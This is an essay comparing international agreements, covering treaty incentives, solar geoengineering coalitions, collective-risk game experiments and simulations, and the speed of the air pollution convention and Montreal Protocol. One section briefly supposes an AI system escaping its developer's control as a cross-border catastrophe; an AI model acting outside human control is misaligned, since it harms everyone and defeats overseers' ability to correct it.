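Barrett compared the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols to show how much the incentives for outsiders matter. Kyoto set emission limits only for the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit from their cuts without making any themselves, and the wealthy countries had no assurance that their cuts would solve the problem. Montreal's trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out.

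Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments wrote such different treaties. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer had fairly cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels cost much more. Higher energy prices would have most hurt poor people in countries that had done least to cause the problem. Energy companies, which stood to lose business, also put pressure on their governments. If Anomaly is right, copying Montreal's sanctions into a climate treaty would not have been enough, since governments facing such high costs might have refused to sign.

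### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere. The difficulty may be stopping a few countries from doing this on everyone's behalf, whereas the difficulty with emission cuts is getting enough countries to act.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called this the free-driver problem. Unlike a free rider, a free driver may do too much, because the technique is so cheap that one state that felt endangered could use it alone. If nothing restrains such states, the one that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the whole world. Weitzman warned that this could cause serious friction between countries and even open conflict.

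Weitzman proposed that countries decide on the level of geoengineering by a supermajority vote, and showed that in his model this produces the best outcome for the world. But Finus and Furini (2022) object that he did not explain how countries would come to accept such a rule, or what the majority could do about a country that refused to join.

Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, thought it unlikely that a small actor could sustain geoengineering that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would intervene. A sufficiently powerful coalition might be able to. The researchers used climate-model results to build a game in which countries form coalitions to set the global temperature, and found that members want their coalition to be as small as possible while still strong enough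 to act.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a coalition needs half the world's power to go ahead, and four countries want different amounts of cooling:

| Country | Share of power | Cooling it wants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.5°C |
| B | 25% | 1.3°C |
| C | 20% | 0.5°C |
| D | 25% | None |

A and B together have 55% of the power, enough to act without C. If they average their preferences, they cool the planet by 1.4°C, close to what each wants. If they admit C and average all three preferences, they cool it by only 1.1°C, so they keep C out. In a coalition to cut emissions, by contrast, every extra member helps.

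The result depends on who can join and on what outsiders can do. Ricke and colleagues assumed that countries outside the coalition would not deploy geoengineering themselves, which Finus and Furini consider questionable. Rickels, Quaas and colleagues also studied countries' incentives over the level of cooling, in *Turning the Global Thermostat*. According to Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023), in *SRM on the table*, they found that in a version of the model where any country may join, countries have strong reasons to do so to influence the decision, and a coalition of all countries is the likely outcome. An open-membership rule could therefore matter a great deal, but the first members would have reason to oppose it.

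Pezzoli and colleagues then let coalitions decide on emission cuts as well. They divided the world into 17 regions, used economic output as a measure of power, and looked at the 1,853 coalitions that had at least half of total output but would fall below half if any member left. They first assumed that a coalition collapses when one member leaves. Under that assumption, only one coalition was stable without geoengineering, compared with 493 to 666 with it, depending on how harmful they assumed the side effects to be. When they assumed instead that the remaining members would stay together, no coalition was stable without geoengineering and 91 to 229 were stable with it.

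As in Barrett's three-country coalition, each member is essential. If one leaves, the others no longer have enough power to use geoengineering, so the country that left loses the cooling too. Most of the cooling came from geoengineering rather than extra emission cuts. Canada often rejected coalitions with hot countries that wanted a lot of cooling, and China rejected those that demanded expensive emission cuts.

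A small group might thus be able to cool the planet without reducing the danger for everyone. The harmful side effects are still very uncertain, and countries outside the group would bear some of them without having agreed to the risk. Those countries could also try to counteract the cooling. If the coalition later broke up and stopped spraying, much of the warming it had masked would return quickly. Less powerful states may also be able to act. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) imagines states vulnerable to climate change deploying solar geoengineering themselves, and considers how a bloc of great powers might respond. The case for wide participation is therefore stronger for solar geoengineering than for asteroid defence, even though a small group may be able to pay for both.

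### Are advanced AI and engineered pathogens weakest-link problems?

A single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe with either technology, because an escaped virus or an AI system outside its developer's control could cross borders, however strict the rules are elsewhere. Vision of Earth's blog post *Cooperate or perish* applies this reasoning to biological weapons research, which could endanger everyone even if only one country pursued it. On this view, an agreement among the most careful countries does not reduce the main danger, and could even increase it if risky work moves to countries with looser rules.

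Incentives make cooperation harder on AI than it was on smallpox. No government gained by keeping smallpox, but a government may expect military or commercial advantages from building the most capable AI before its rivals. That gives it a reason not to cooperate even if it knows its own citizens share the danger.

The weakest-link label can be too strict, though. Suppose five countries each have a laboratory with a 1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus. The chance of at least one release is about 4.9%. If three countries close their laboratories and the work doesn't move elsewhere, it falls to about 2%, so a partial agreement removes more than half of the risk. If one of the five laboratories is careless and has a 10% chance instead, the total risk is about 13.5%. Closing the four careful laboratories would reduce it only to 10%, while closing the careless one would reduce it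 to about 4%. A partial agreement can therefore help a lot if countries are similarly careful, but if one is much worse than the others, that country's membership matters more than the number of members. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examined such intermediate cases, which it called weaker-link problems, and found that well-designed institutions can increase cooperation in them.

High costs may also keep the number of states that matter small. Training a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at the time) takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce engineers. A country with none of these cannot be a weak link in training, though it could still matter in other ways, for example by hosting a data centre for a foreign company. If the two outsiders in the worked example cannot carry out the dangerous activity, only the three members count, and the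 smallest effort is 90 instead of 10. A minilateral agreement could then reduce the danger almost as much as a global one, provided that it included every state able to build such models.

This reply is less convincing for pathogens. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Designing something more dangerous would take more skill, but it might not require an input that a few governments control. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, but a customer who is refused can go to one that does not screen. An agreement on screening therefore needs to cover nearly every supplier, even if most states have no suppliers.

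Falling costs weaken the reply for AI as well. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and the cost halves every year. After five years it would be about $310 million, and after ten about $10 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford. An agreement among the few states able to pay $10 billion would cover every possible developer at first, but only a small fraction of them a decade later. The agreement would still give its members time, but they would need to admit new countries as those became capable, or find a defence before the technology spread. The cost can also fall suddenly, because once a developer publishes a finished model or a thief copies it, an outsider needs only enough computing power to run it.

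Defences are partly a best-shot problem, where the outcome depends on the most successful single effort. One well-funded group could develop a vaccine that works against many viruses, or a reliable method for keeping AI systems under human control, and give it to everyone. But a safety method protects the world only if the least careful developer also uses it, and that developer may refuse if the method makes its product slower or more expensive.

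## Do models and experiments favour starting with regional agreements?

Even if every country must eventually help to reduce a risk, it might make sense for a few regions to start. They could make cooperation normal among their members, and a later global agreement could bring in everyone else. Researchers have tested this idea with computer simulations and games that students play for real money, nearly always with climate change in mind.

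### The collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, players pay toward a shared target and risk losing whatever they have left if the group misses it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, all the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

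The players' best course as a group depends on that probability. The table shows how much each player can expect to take home:

| Chance of loss if the group misses | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

At a 90% risk of loss, the group does five times better by paying, but only about half of the groups reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the others missed it by a small margin. That is the worst result, because the players have paid and will probably still lose what they have left.

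The groups failed partly because each player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other five pay nothing, a player who gives all €40 still leaves the fund €80 short and has wasted the money. If the others have already paid enough, nobody needs to give any more. Paying therefore benefits a player only if it might decide whether the fund reaches its target, whereas in Barrett's participation game every contribution does some good.

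### Enforcement by small groups and by the whole world

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) simulates this game and adds fines for free riders. Its 100 simulated players repeatedly form random groups of four, and a group reaches its target if at least three members contribute. A contribution costs 10% of a player's starting money. Some players are enforcers, who contribute and also pay a 3% tax to support an institution that fines free riders 30%. Players tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally switch strategy at random.

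In one version, the institutions are local, and one enforcer in a group of four is enough to fine that group's free riders. In the other, a single global institution fines every free rider once 25 of the 100 players are enforcers.

With a 20% chance of loss, 56.6% of groups reached their targets under local institutions, compared with 0.05% under the global one. With a 50% chance of loss, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%. Local enforcement therefore made a large difference at the lower risk but almost none at the higher risk, where the danger alone was enough to make players contribute.

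If only ten of the 100 players are enforcers, a global institution can't start, because it needs 25. But about 35% of randomly formed groups of four include at least one enforcer, and those groups can fine their free riders immediately.

The global institution also collapses after it succeeds. Once it has driven out the free riders, the enforcers are still paying a tax to support an institution that has no one left to fine, so players who contribute without paying the tax do better. The number of enforcers then falls below 25, the fines stop and free riding returns. Local institutions last longer because a few enforcers scattered across the population can still protect many groups.

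Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, extended this model by letting enforcers reward contributors as well as fine free riders. With a 20% chance of loss, the share of groups that reached their targets was:

| Who enforces | Fines only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| One global institution | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Local institutions | 56.6% | 99.87% |

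The reward figure is very high, but the rewards are so cheap that no government could run a fund on the same terms. One enforcer pays a tax worth 3% of a player's starting money, and every contributor in the group, including the enforcer, receives 30%, so four contributors together receive 120%. A player who contributes in such a group makes a profit even if the group misses its target, so it would be surprising if many refused.

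Sun and colleagues also tried a version in which the size of the incentives depended on how much the enforcers had paid in. Local institutions still did better than a global one, and rewards better than fines. But the gains were smaller, and when the fund paid out only twice what it took in, success could fall close to zero for every mix of fines and rewards. The advantage of rewards may not carry over to other dangers. Sun and colleagues cite a study of unsafe AI development in which punishment by other players worked better than rewards from them.

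A newer model points to a smaller benefit. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025) modelled groups of eight, of which six had to contribute, and institutions that paid out twice what they took in. The probability of loss needed for half of the groups to succeed was 75.5% with no institutions, 69.5% with local fines, 67.5% with local rewards, and 64% when the enforcers in each group voted on which to use. They did not compare these local institutions with a global one.

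All these models measure success group by group, which suits local enforcement. Each group has its own target, and a group that reaches it is safe whatever happens to the others. This fits a set of separate regional problems better than a single global one. The 56.6% figure therefore means that just over half of the groups reached their own targets. It does not measure how often the whole population would have met a common target.

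### Shifting from local to global agreements

Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, asked how cooperation might spread from a few regions to the world. Their basic simulation has eight regions with 18 players each, who can be thought of as countries. Each country either cuts its emissions deeply ("mitigates") or makes only mild cuts. Mitigating always costs a country more than it gains, so no country has a financial reason to do it unless others impose sanctions.

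The simulation repeats these steps:

1. The program picks one country at random, which may then reconsider its policy.
2. In 95% of decisions, the country compares its policy with the alternative. It is more likely to switch if the alternative pays better and if many countries in its region already follow it.
3. In the other 5%, the country chooses at random. This stands for events that override the usual calculation, such as a climate disaster that builds support for mitigation or an energy shortage that weakens it.
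4. Once about half of the countries covered by an agreement mitigate, sanctions on the others take effect. The sanctions also cost the mitigating countries something, but less than they cost the countries that refuse.

Under a local agreement, half of the 18 countries in a region must mitigate before sanctions begin, and the sanctions apply only in that region. Under a global agreement, half of all 144 countries must mitigate, and the sanctions then apply everywhere.

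In the basic simulation, mitigation never reached the required half when there were only global agreements. A few countries mitigated by chance, found it costly and stopped. With only local agreements, one region after another reached its own majority by chance, and sanctions then kept its members from stopping. Eventually every region mitigated.

A small region is far more likely than the whole world to reach a majority by chance. Suppose each country independently has a 20% chance of mitigating at a given moment. There is then about a 0.4% chance that at least nine of a region's 18 countries are mitigating, and about a 3% chance that this happens in at least one of eight regions. The chance that at least 72 of all 144 countries are mitigating is less than one in a trillion. In the simulation, countries also influence their neighbours, so the odds differ, but small groups have the same kind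 of advantage.

Local agreements are slow, however, because each region has to wait for a chance event to start its own change, and regions that have already changed can't put pressure on the rest. Karatayev and colleagues tested starting with local agreements and shifting to a global one once about 40% of countries were mitigating. This more than doubled the speed at which mitigation spread, measured by the time until 80% of countries mitigated. The shift beat a purely local approach in all 100 runs.

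The timing matters because local sanctions gradually give way to global ones. If global sanctions are as effective as local ones, the model's formulas imply that a region where hardly any countries mitigate faces about 6% of the full sanctions when 40% of the world mitigates, 44% when half does and 87% when 60% does. The pressure on reluctant regions therefore grows quickly just after the shift.

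If the shift comes at 20% instead, the regions that started first will have lost most of their local sanctions by the time 30% of the world mitigates, and the global ones will have barely begun. Even in a region where every country mitigates, a country that stopped mitigating would then face only about 14% of the full sanctions. Karatayev and colleagues found that shifting too early can hold mitigation at a low level for a long time. Shifting too late wastes the benefit of global sanctions.

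### Rivalry, costs and large emitters

Economic rivalry between regions makes the global stage more important. If two regions compete closely, each has reason to let the other bear the cost of mitigation first. Sanctions under a local agreement can penalise countries inside a region, but they don't remove the advantage a rival region gains by not mitigating. In the simulation, some regions with strong rivals never mitigated under local agreements alone, but the shift to global sanctions could get them to do so.

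Falling costs had a similar effect. In one version, mitigation became cheaper as more countries in the region adopted it, for example because local firms learned to build the equipment. This increased the benefit of the shift by 19%. Regions that had made little progress still faced high costs, so they needed more of a push from outside.

Countries could instead try for local and global agreements at the same time. Whether this helps depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the countries that make it. For example, if a few European countries refuse to trade with every country that doesn't mitigate, they may hurt themselves more than they hurt anyone else. When failure did a lot of harm, countries did better by concentrating on their own regions first. Otherwise, trying both at once made little difference, because the global attempts failed at first and the local agreements became redundant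 later.

The basic simulation treats all countries as equal. Karatayev and colleagues also ran a version in which the largest emitter produced 28% of world emissions on average, and large emitters could have more influence over whether an agreement took effect. Agreements came sooner in this version, because a few large emitters could bring one into force without a majority of countries. They came sooner still when the largest emitters met in a group of two or three. Karatayev and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink or reverse if those countries were also rivals. Moving from local to global agreements was still the fastest route, or tied for fastest.

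This version favours starting with a minilateral agreement rather than a strictly regional one. An agreement between China and the United States, which are not neighbours, would cover far more emissions than most agreements among neighbouring countries.

The model leaves out some of the main political obstacles. In it, once half the countries support sanctions, the other half cannot block them. Karatayev and colleagues suggest that countries could vote for tariffs through existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but the WTO normally decides by consensus. In the model, a country that supports sanctions in its own region also supports global ones, whereas real governments might prefer to keep a regional agreement that already suits them, especially if a global one would weaken its rules. The simulation therefore shows how regional agreements could make a global one easier to reach,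 but not whether their members would be willing to join it.

These models are also less independent than they appear. Vítor Vasconcelos worked on the 2013 model and both 2021 models, and Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco worked on the 2013 and 2025 models. The models share the same basic method, in which players copy more successful players, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models with unrelated methods would be.

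### Dividing real players into smaller groups

The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for a polycentric approach to climate change, in which many groups of different sizes act without waiting for a global solution. She expected people to join in when they also gained something locally, such as a lower energy bill. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested some of these ideas with 396 students at four German universities.

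The students played in 44 groups of nine. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. Each group's target was €180, or €20 per player. If a group missed it, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. The payments went toward newspaper advertisements about climate change, whether or not the group reached the target.

Some groups stayed whole, while others consisted of three subgroups of three, each with its own target of €60. All three subgroups still depended on the total of €180. There were four versions, and the average totals below follow roughly from the number of €2 and €4 payments that players made:

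| Version | Groups | Average total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 10 | about €173 |
| Divided, nothing else | 10 | about €178 |
| Divided, with a refund | 12 | about €186 |
| Divided, with sanctions between subgroups | 12 | about €176 |

In the refund version, players received extra money if their own subgroup came close to its target. Each player got €0.50 if the subgroup reached €52, rising to €8 at €60, and kept the money even if the whole group failed. The refund represented the savings from a local investment such as an efficient heating plant.

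Milinski and Marotzke mainly compared the undivided groups with the divided groups that got the refund. These divided groups paid more, a difference that only just met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Milinski and Marotzke describe division with a refund as about 30% more successful at reaching the target, and take the result as support for Ostrom.

That comparison changes two things at once, the division into smaller groups and the refund. Comparing the undivided groups with the divided groups that got no refund shows the effect of division more clearly. They differ by only about €5, or 3% of the target. Milinski and Marotzke report no statistical test of this difference, and with ten groups on each side it could easily be chance. Adding the refund is associated with about €8 more. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that local benefits encourage people to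 contribute, but very little to the idea that smaller groups do so by themselves.

The refund was also generous. It averaged €6.40 per player, or about €58 for a group of nine, and the experimenters paid it. Such a payment could still be worthwhile if a few extra euros decide whether a group reaches its target. For governments, the closest equivalent is a measure whose local benefits offset part of its cost, such as replacing coal plants that also pollute the local air. If a safety measure brings no local benefit, someone else would have to provide the money.

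No version gave a refund to an undivided group, so nine players with a common refund might have done just as well.

### Why sanctions between subgroups failed

In the sanctions version, each subgroup could vote to punish another. If at least two of a subgroup's three members chose the same target, each of its members paid €0.50 and each member of the target subgroup lost €2. Every player received a separate €15 to cover these costs.

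Players imposed sanctions about nine times per group over the ten rounds. The subgroups that contributed least received the most sanctions. Yet groups with sanctions contributed no more than divided groups without them.

The fines fell on everyone in the subgroup. Suppose one of its three members pays nothing and the other two pay their fair share of €2 each. When another subgroup imposes a sanction, all three lose €2. The free rider may pay more in later rounds, but the other two have been fined for something they didn't do. After the first sanction, players who had been fined despite paying their share contributed an average of €1.97 per round, compared with €2.37 for similar players in groups without sanctions. Their smaller contributions cancelled out the increase from the free riders.

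When two subgroups imposed sanctions together, the punished subgroup raised its total to slightly above the fair €6 in the next round, but the effect soon faded.

Milinski and Marotzke present this result as contrary to the prediction of Vasconcelos and colleagues that local sanctions would help. It is a reason for caution in applying that prediction to blocs, but it only partly tests the model. In the model, enforcers fine individual free riders inside their own group, and each group's safety depends on meeting its own target. In the experiment, outsiders fine a whole subgroup, and the safety of all three subgroups depends on meeting one shared target.

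The difference matters for agreements between blocs because a tariff on everything from a customs union would hit members that had kept their promises as well as those that had broken them. If the experiment's result also applies to blocs, the bloc would do better to discipline its own members, or outsiders would need a way to penalise only the country responsible.

### Does the size of the group matter by itself?

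In *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016) had 720 students in China play the collective-risk game in groups of two, five or ten. Each player started with 20 units of money, and a group met its target if its members contributed an average of ten units each over ten rounds. A group that missed its target usually faced a 50% chance of losing everything.

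Without punishment, players contributed an average of 7.6 units in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten. The target per person was the same in all groups, so the larger groups did not fail because each player had to contribute more. But each player had less influence in a larger group. A player who contributed the maximum every round could meet the whole target in a pair, but only a fifth of it in a group of ten.

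Jiang and colleagues then introduced a fine of three units for players who paid nothing in a round. Each fine also cost the group one unit, shared among its members. They set the probability of a fine in advance, so players did not decide whom to punish. Unlikely fines made little difference, but when the fine was certain, players in groups of all three sizes paid about ten units on average, and every group of ten reached its target.

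Fines clearly changed behaviour only when the chance of being fined was above 80%, although a moderate chance should have been enough to persuade a rational group. With a 50% chance of loss, players can expect ten units each whether everybody pays a fair share or nobody does, so even a small expected fine makes paying the better choice. But players who paid nothing consistently underestimated how likely they were to be fined.

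Jiang and colleagues interpret their results as confirming Olson's argument that large groups find it harder to provide a common benefit. The evidence for the largest size is limited, because only 16 groups had ten players, with roughly four groups at each of four levels of punishment. The result with guaranteed fines also gives some hope for large agreements, because it suggests that size may matter much less if inspectors can detect nearly every violation and a penalty reliably follows.

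Large groups do not always contribute less than small ones, even without punishment. In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) found that large groups did as well as small ones under some conditions. Their games had no target, and what each player got back from a contribution did not have to shrink as the group grew. Suppose every dollar in a common fund pays 30 cents to each player. A player who gives a dollar loses 70 cents whether the group has four players or 100, so the temptation to free ride is the same. But the dollar creates $1.20 of benefits in the small group and $30 in the large one, so a player who cares at all about the others has more reason to give in the large group.

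The results of the two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. A target is harder for a larger group to reach when players have to rely on each other and each has less influence over the result. When every contribution does some good regardless of what others do, the number of players may matter less than what each gets back. Cutting emissions is closer to the second case if each tonne avoided reduces the damage, and closer to the first if the main danger is a sudden change above some temperature.

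### From students and simulated players to states

Experiments can show how people respond to a rule when little else differs between groups. The failed sanctions are a good example, because few people would have predicted from the rules alone that fair players would cut their contributions. Simulations can show whether a proposed mechanism works at all and which assumptions it needs. Neither method can establish how likely 18 real governments are to form a regional agreement.

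The students in Milinski and Marotzke's experiment did not have to negotiate an agreement. The experimenters assigned them to subgroups and set three targets of €60 that added up to the required €180. In climate talks, deciding how much each country should cut is one of the hardest parts. The students also couldn't refuse to take part. The experiment therefore tested whether people would carry out an arrangement once it existed, and left out leakage and free riding by non-members.

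Random subgroups are also a poor stand-in for regions, because the ties and quarrels between neighbours could matter more than having three members instead of nine.

Governments can also talk to each other, whereas Milinski and Marotzke's players were anonymous and acted through computers. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment, in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. Experiments without communication may therefore underestimate what a large conference can achieve.

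Milinski and Marotzke describe an earlier, less encouraging experiment in which players elected representatives to act for them, as voters choose governments. They tended to elect selfish players, who held out until the other representatives made up the shortfall. The groups still averted the simulated disaster, but the more cooperative side bore the burden. Governments that act first in a region could likewise have to make up for those that follow.

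The simulations also do not show how long local agreements would take to succeed, because their steps do not correspond to any particular number of years. Local agreements succeed in them because regions can fail repeatedly until a favourable chance event occurs. This may be acceptable for a danger that builds up over decades, but if a catastrophe could come within a few years, there might not be time for one region after another to succeed this way.

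## Do smaller groups adapt their rules faster?

Supporters of small groups expect them to respond faster when the science or the technology changes, since fewer governments have to approve each new rule. Treaty records show how many years an agreement takes, which simulations cannot do. This section compares three agreements of very different sizes: a regional treaty on air pollution in Europe and North America, the global Montreal Protocol, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers a bloc.

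| Agreement | Proposed, or talks opened | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sulphur protocol of the air pollution convention | 1983 | July 1985 | September 1987 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 |

The global treaty took about two years, the bloc's law just over three, and the regional protocol about four. These dates flatter the Montreal Protocol a little, because governments had already argued about ozone for several years and had signed a framework treaty in 1985. The main later changes to the two treaties show a clearer difference:

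| Change | Adopted | In force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air: limits on nitrogen oxides | October 1988 | February 1991 | 2.3 |
| Air: limits on solvent and fuel vapours | November 1991 | September 1997 | 5.9 |
| Air: sulphur limits based on what ecosystems tolerate | June 1994 | August 1998 | 4.1 |
| Air: Gothenburg Protocol, covering four pollutants | November 1999 | May 2005 | 5.5 |
| Air: tighter Gothenburg limits for 2020 | May 2012 | October 2019 | 7.4 |
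| Ozone: end to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000 | June 1990 | March 1991 | 0.7 |
| Ozone: the same deadline moved to 1996 | November 1992 | September 1993 | 0.8 |
| Ozone: faster end to HCFCs, the first substitutes | September 2007 | May 2008 | 0.6 |
| Ozone: limits on HFCs, the next substitutes | October 2016 | January 2019 | 2.2 |

It took more than two years for enough countries to ratify each change to the regional treaty, whereas tightening the global treaty's existing limits took less than a year each time.

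### From a uniform cut to targeted ones

In the 1960s, scientists investigating acid rain found that much of the pollution killing fish and forests came from thousands of kilometres away, according to UNECE's *40 years of cooperation under the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2019). UNECE is the UN's commission for Europe, North America and Central Asia. Countries on both sides of the Cold War signed the convention in 1979. The convention itself set no emission limits. Members add them in separate protocols, each binding only the countries that ratify it.

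The first sulphur protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, required each member to cut its sulphur emissions, or the part that crossed its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Using the same figure for every country kept the negotiations simple, and 21 countries signed. But the uniform target did not account for the fact that a tonne of sulphur does much more harm in some places than in others.

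Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur a year. The wind carries 40% of A's emissions, but only 10% of B's, to a forest that can absorb 30 units a year without lasting damage. The forest receives 50. If both countries cut their emissions by 30%, it still receives 35 and the damage continues. If A alone halves its emissions, the forest receives 30, and total emissions fall by 50 units instead of 60.

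The amount that an ecosystem can absorb is called its critical load. Members first based sulphur limits on critical loads in the Oslo Protocol of 1994, using a shared monitoring network and a shared computer model called RAINS, which its developers later expanded into GAINS. The model works in four steps:

1. It estimates each country's future emissions.
2. It calculates where the wind will carry them.
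3. It compares the amount that lands in each place with the critical load there.
4. It searches for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a chosen goal.

Negotiators still have to choose the goal and decide who pays, which is hard when one country bears the whole cost, as in the example. But they have much less reason to argue about where each country's sulphur lands.

Britain had refused to sign the 1985 protocol, yet it accepted an 80% cut by 2010 under the 1994 one. The new method may have helped to persuade it, but British power companies were also switching from coal to gas, which made the cut much cheaper.

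### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

A government that already plans to cut its emissions has little to lose by signing a treaty that requires the cut. Suppose ten countries consider a treaty for a 30% reduction. Five are building nuclear power stations and expect to cut by 35% anyway, so they join. The other five expect to cut by 5% and stay out. Ten years later, every member has complied and members have cut seven times as much as non-members, but both groups would have cut the same amounts without the treaty.

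*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that most treaties required only modest departures from what states would have done without them. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered little because states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. The paper describes this as a selection problem, since states may have complied because they chose treaties that were easy to keep.

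In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) found that countries that ratified the 1985 sulphur protocol cut their emissions significantly. But after accounting for the fact that countries chose whether to join, they found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

A later study, summarised by the London School of Economics, came to the opposite conclusion. It used new emissions data to estimate what would have happened without the 1985 protocol and the two that followed it, on nitrogen oxides and on solvent and fuel vapours. The study attributed sizeable reductions to the three protocols. Both results depend on estimates of what Europe would have emitted without the protocols, so the effect of the 1985 protocol is still in dispute.

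The selection problem also makes speed a poor measure of success, because governments can agree quickly if they promise very little. Downs and colleagues report that Mediterranean countries reached a consensus on pollution by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and that the pollution then got worse.

Tightening a treaty increases what a country can gain by cheating, so the penalty for cheating has to grow too. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

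Governments can sometimes solve this by changing what they check. Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as international rules allowed. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which are much easier to check than discharges at sea. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The rules came from a global body, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but it took more than two decades to find an approach that worked.

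### The slow revision of the Gothenburg Protocol

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 applied the critical-load method to sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia, and solvent and fuel vapours together. In 2012 its members set tighter limits for 2020 and added fine particles. The United Nations' *Amendment of the text and annexes II to IX to the Protocol* records that members must adopt such an amendment by consensus, and that two thirds of them must then formally accept it before it takes effect. The 2012 amendment took effect in October 2019, less than three months before 2020 began. Italy accepted it only on 24 December 2025, according to a United Nations notice.

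The EU moved faster than the treaty. In 2016 it wrote its members' 2020 limits into its own law, which made them binding almost three years before the amendment entered into force. By 2024, 21 of the 27 members were meeting their current limits for all five pollutants, according to the Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat's *Acid News* (2026). EU emissions of sulphur dioxide had fallen by 86% since 2005, but emissions of ammonia, which comes mostly from farming, had fallen by only 18%. EU law and the treaty cover many of the same emissions, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall either one caused.

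Members began reviewing the Gothenburg Protocol in December 2019, two months after the amendment took effect (UNECE, 2022), and launched a revision four years later. In December 2025 they agreed on a goal of halving the harm to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040, according to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, by the Swedish campaign group AirClim.

Members have yet to make several important choices, including whether to halve the harm to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. The first option would require much deeper cuts, especially in ammonia. Members have chosen to calculate health damage as if the population stayed the same. Older people are more vulnerable to polluted air, so leaving out ageing makes future damage look smaller, and AirClim expects fairly modest new targets for the EU as a result.

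Members also disagree about the technical annexes, which set detailed standards for factories, vehicles and farms. At a meeting in May 2026, EU negotiators said they understood that the large number of requirements was one of the main barriers to ratification, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026). They proposed shortening the annexes to cover only the most important sources of pollution and moving the details into guidance. But they wanted minimum standards no weaker than today's, because emission targets might be ineffective without them. Britain had earlier argued that the farming rules should be voluntary.

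These disputes show that a regional agreement can have trouble even with members that broadly support it. The convention also aims for more countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia to ratify the protocol. Some of these countries lack good emissions data, so EU negotiators suggested giving them interim targets based on the GAINS model.

The EU supports extending the talks to 2028. If ratification then took as long as last time, the new limits would enter into force around 2035, sixteen years after the review began and five years before the 2040 deadline. The convention's governing body next meets from 7 to 10 December 2026, according to the United Nations timetable.

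### How the Montreal Protocol became fast

The Montreal Protocol is global now, but it began mainly with the countries that produced and used the most CFCs. It could take effect once eleven countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten years longer. Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express.

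The trade restrictions that discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty took effect in stages. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

These limits became stronger as the treaty grew. Suppose a country outside the treaty makes refrigerators with CFCs. If members account for 20% of world demand, it can still sell to the other 80%. If they account for 80%, it loses most of its foreign market and has few places left to buy the chemicals. Each new member therefore gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join, whereas in Barrett's participation game, growing membership increases the benefits outsiders get without joining.

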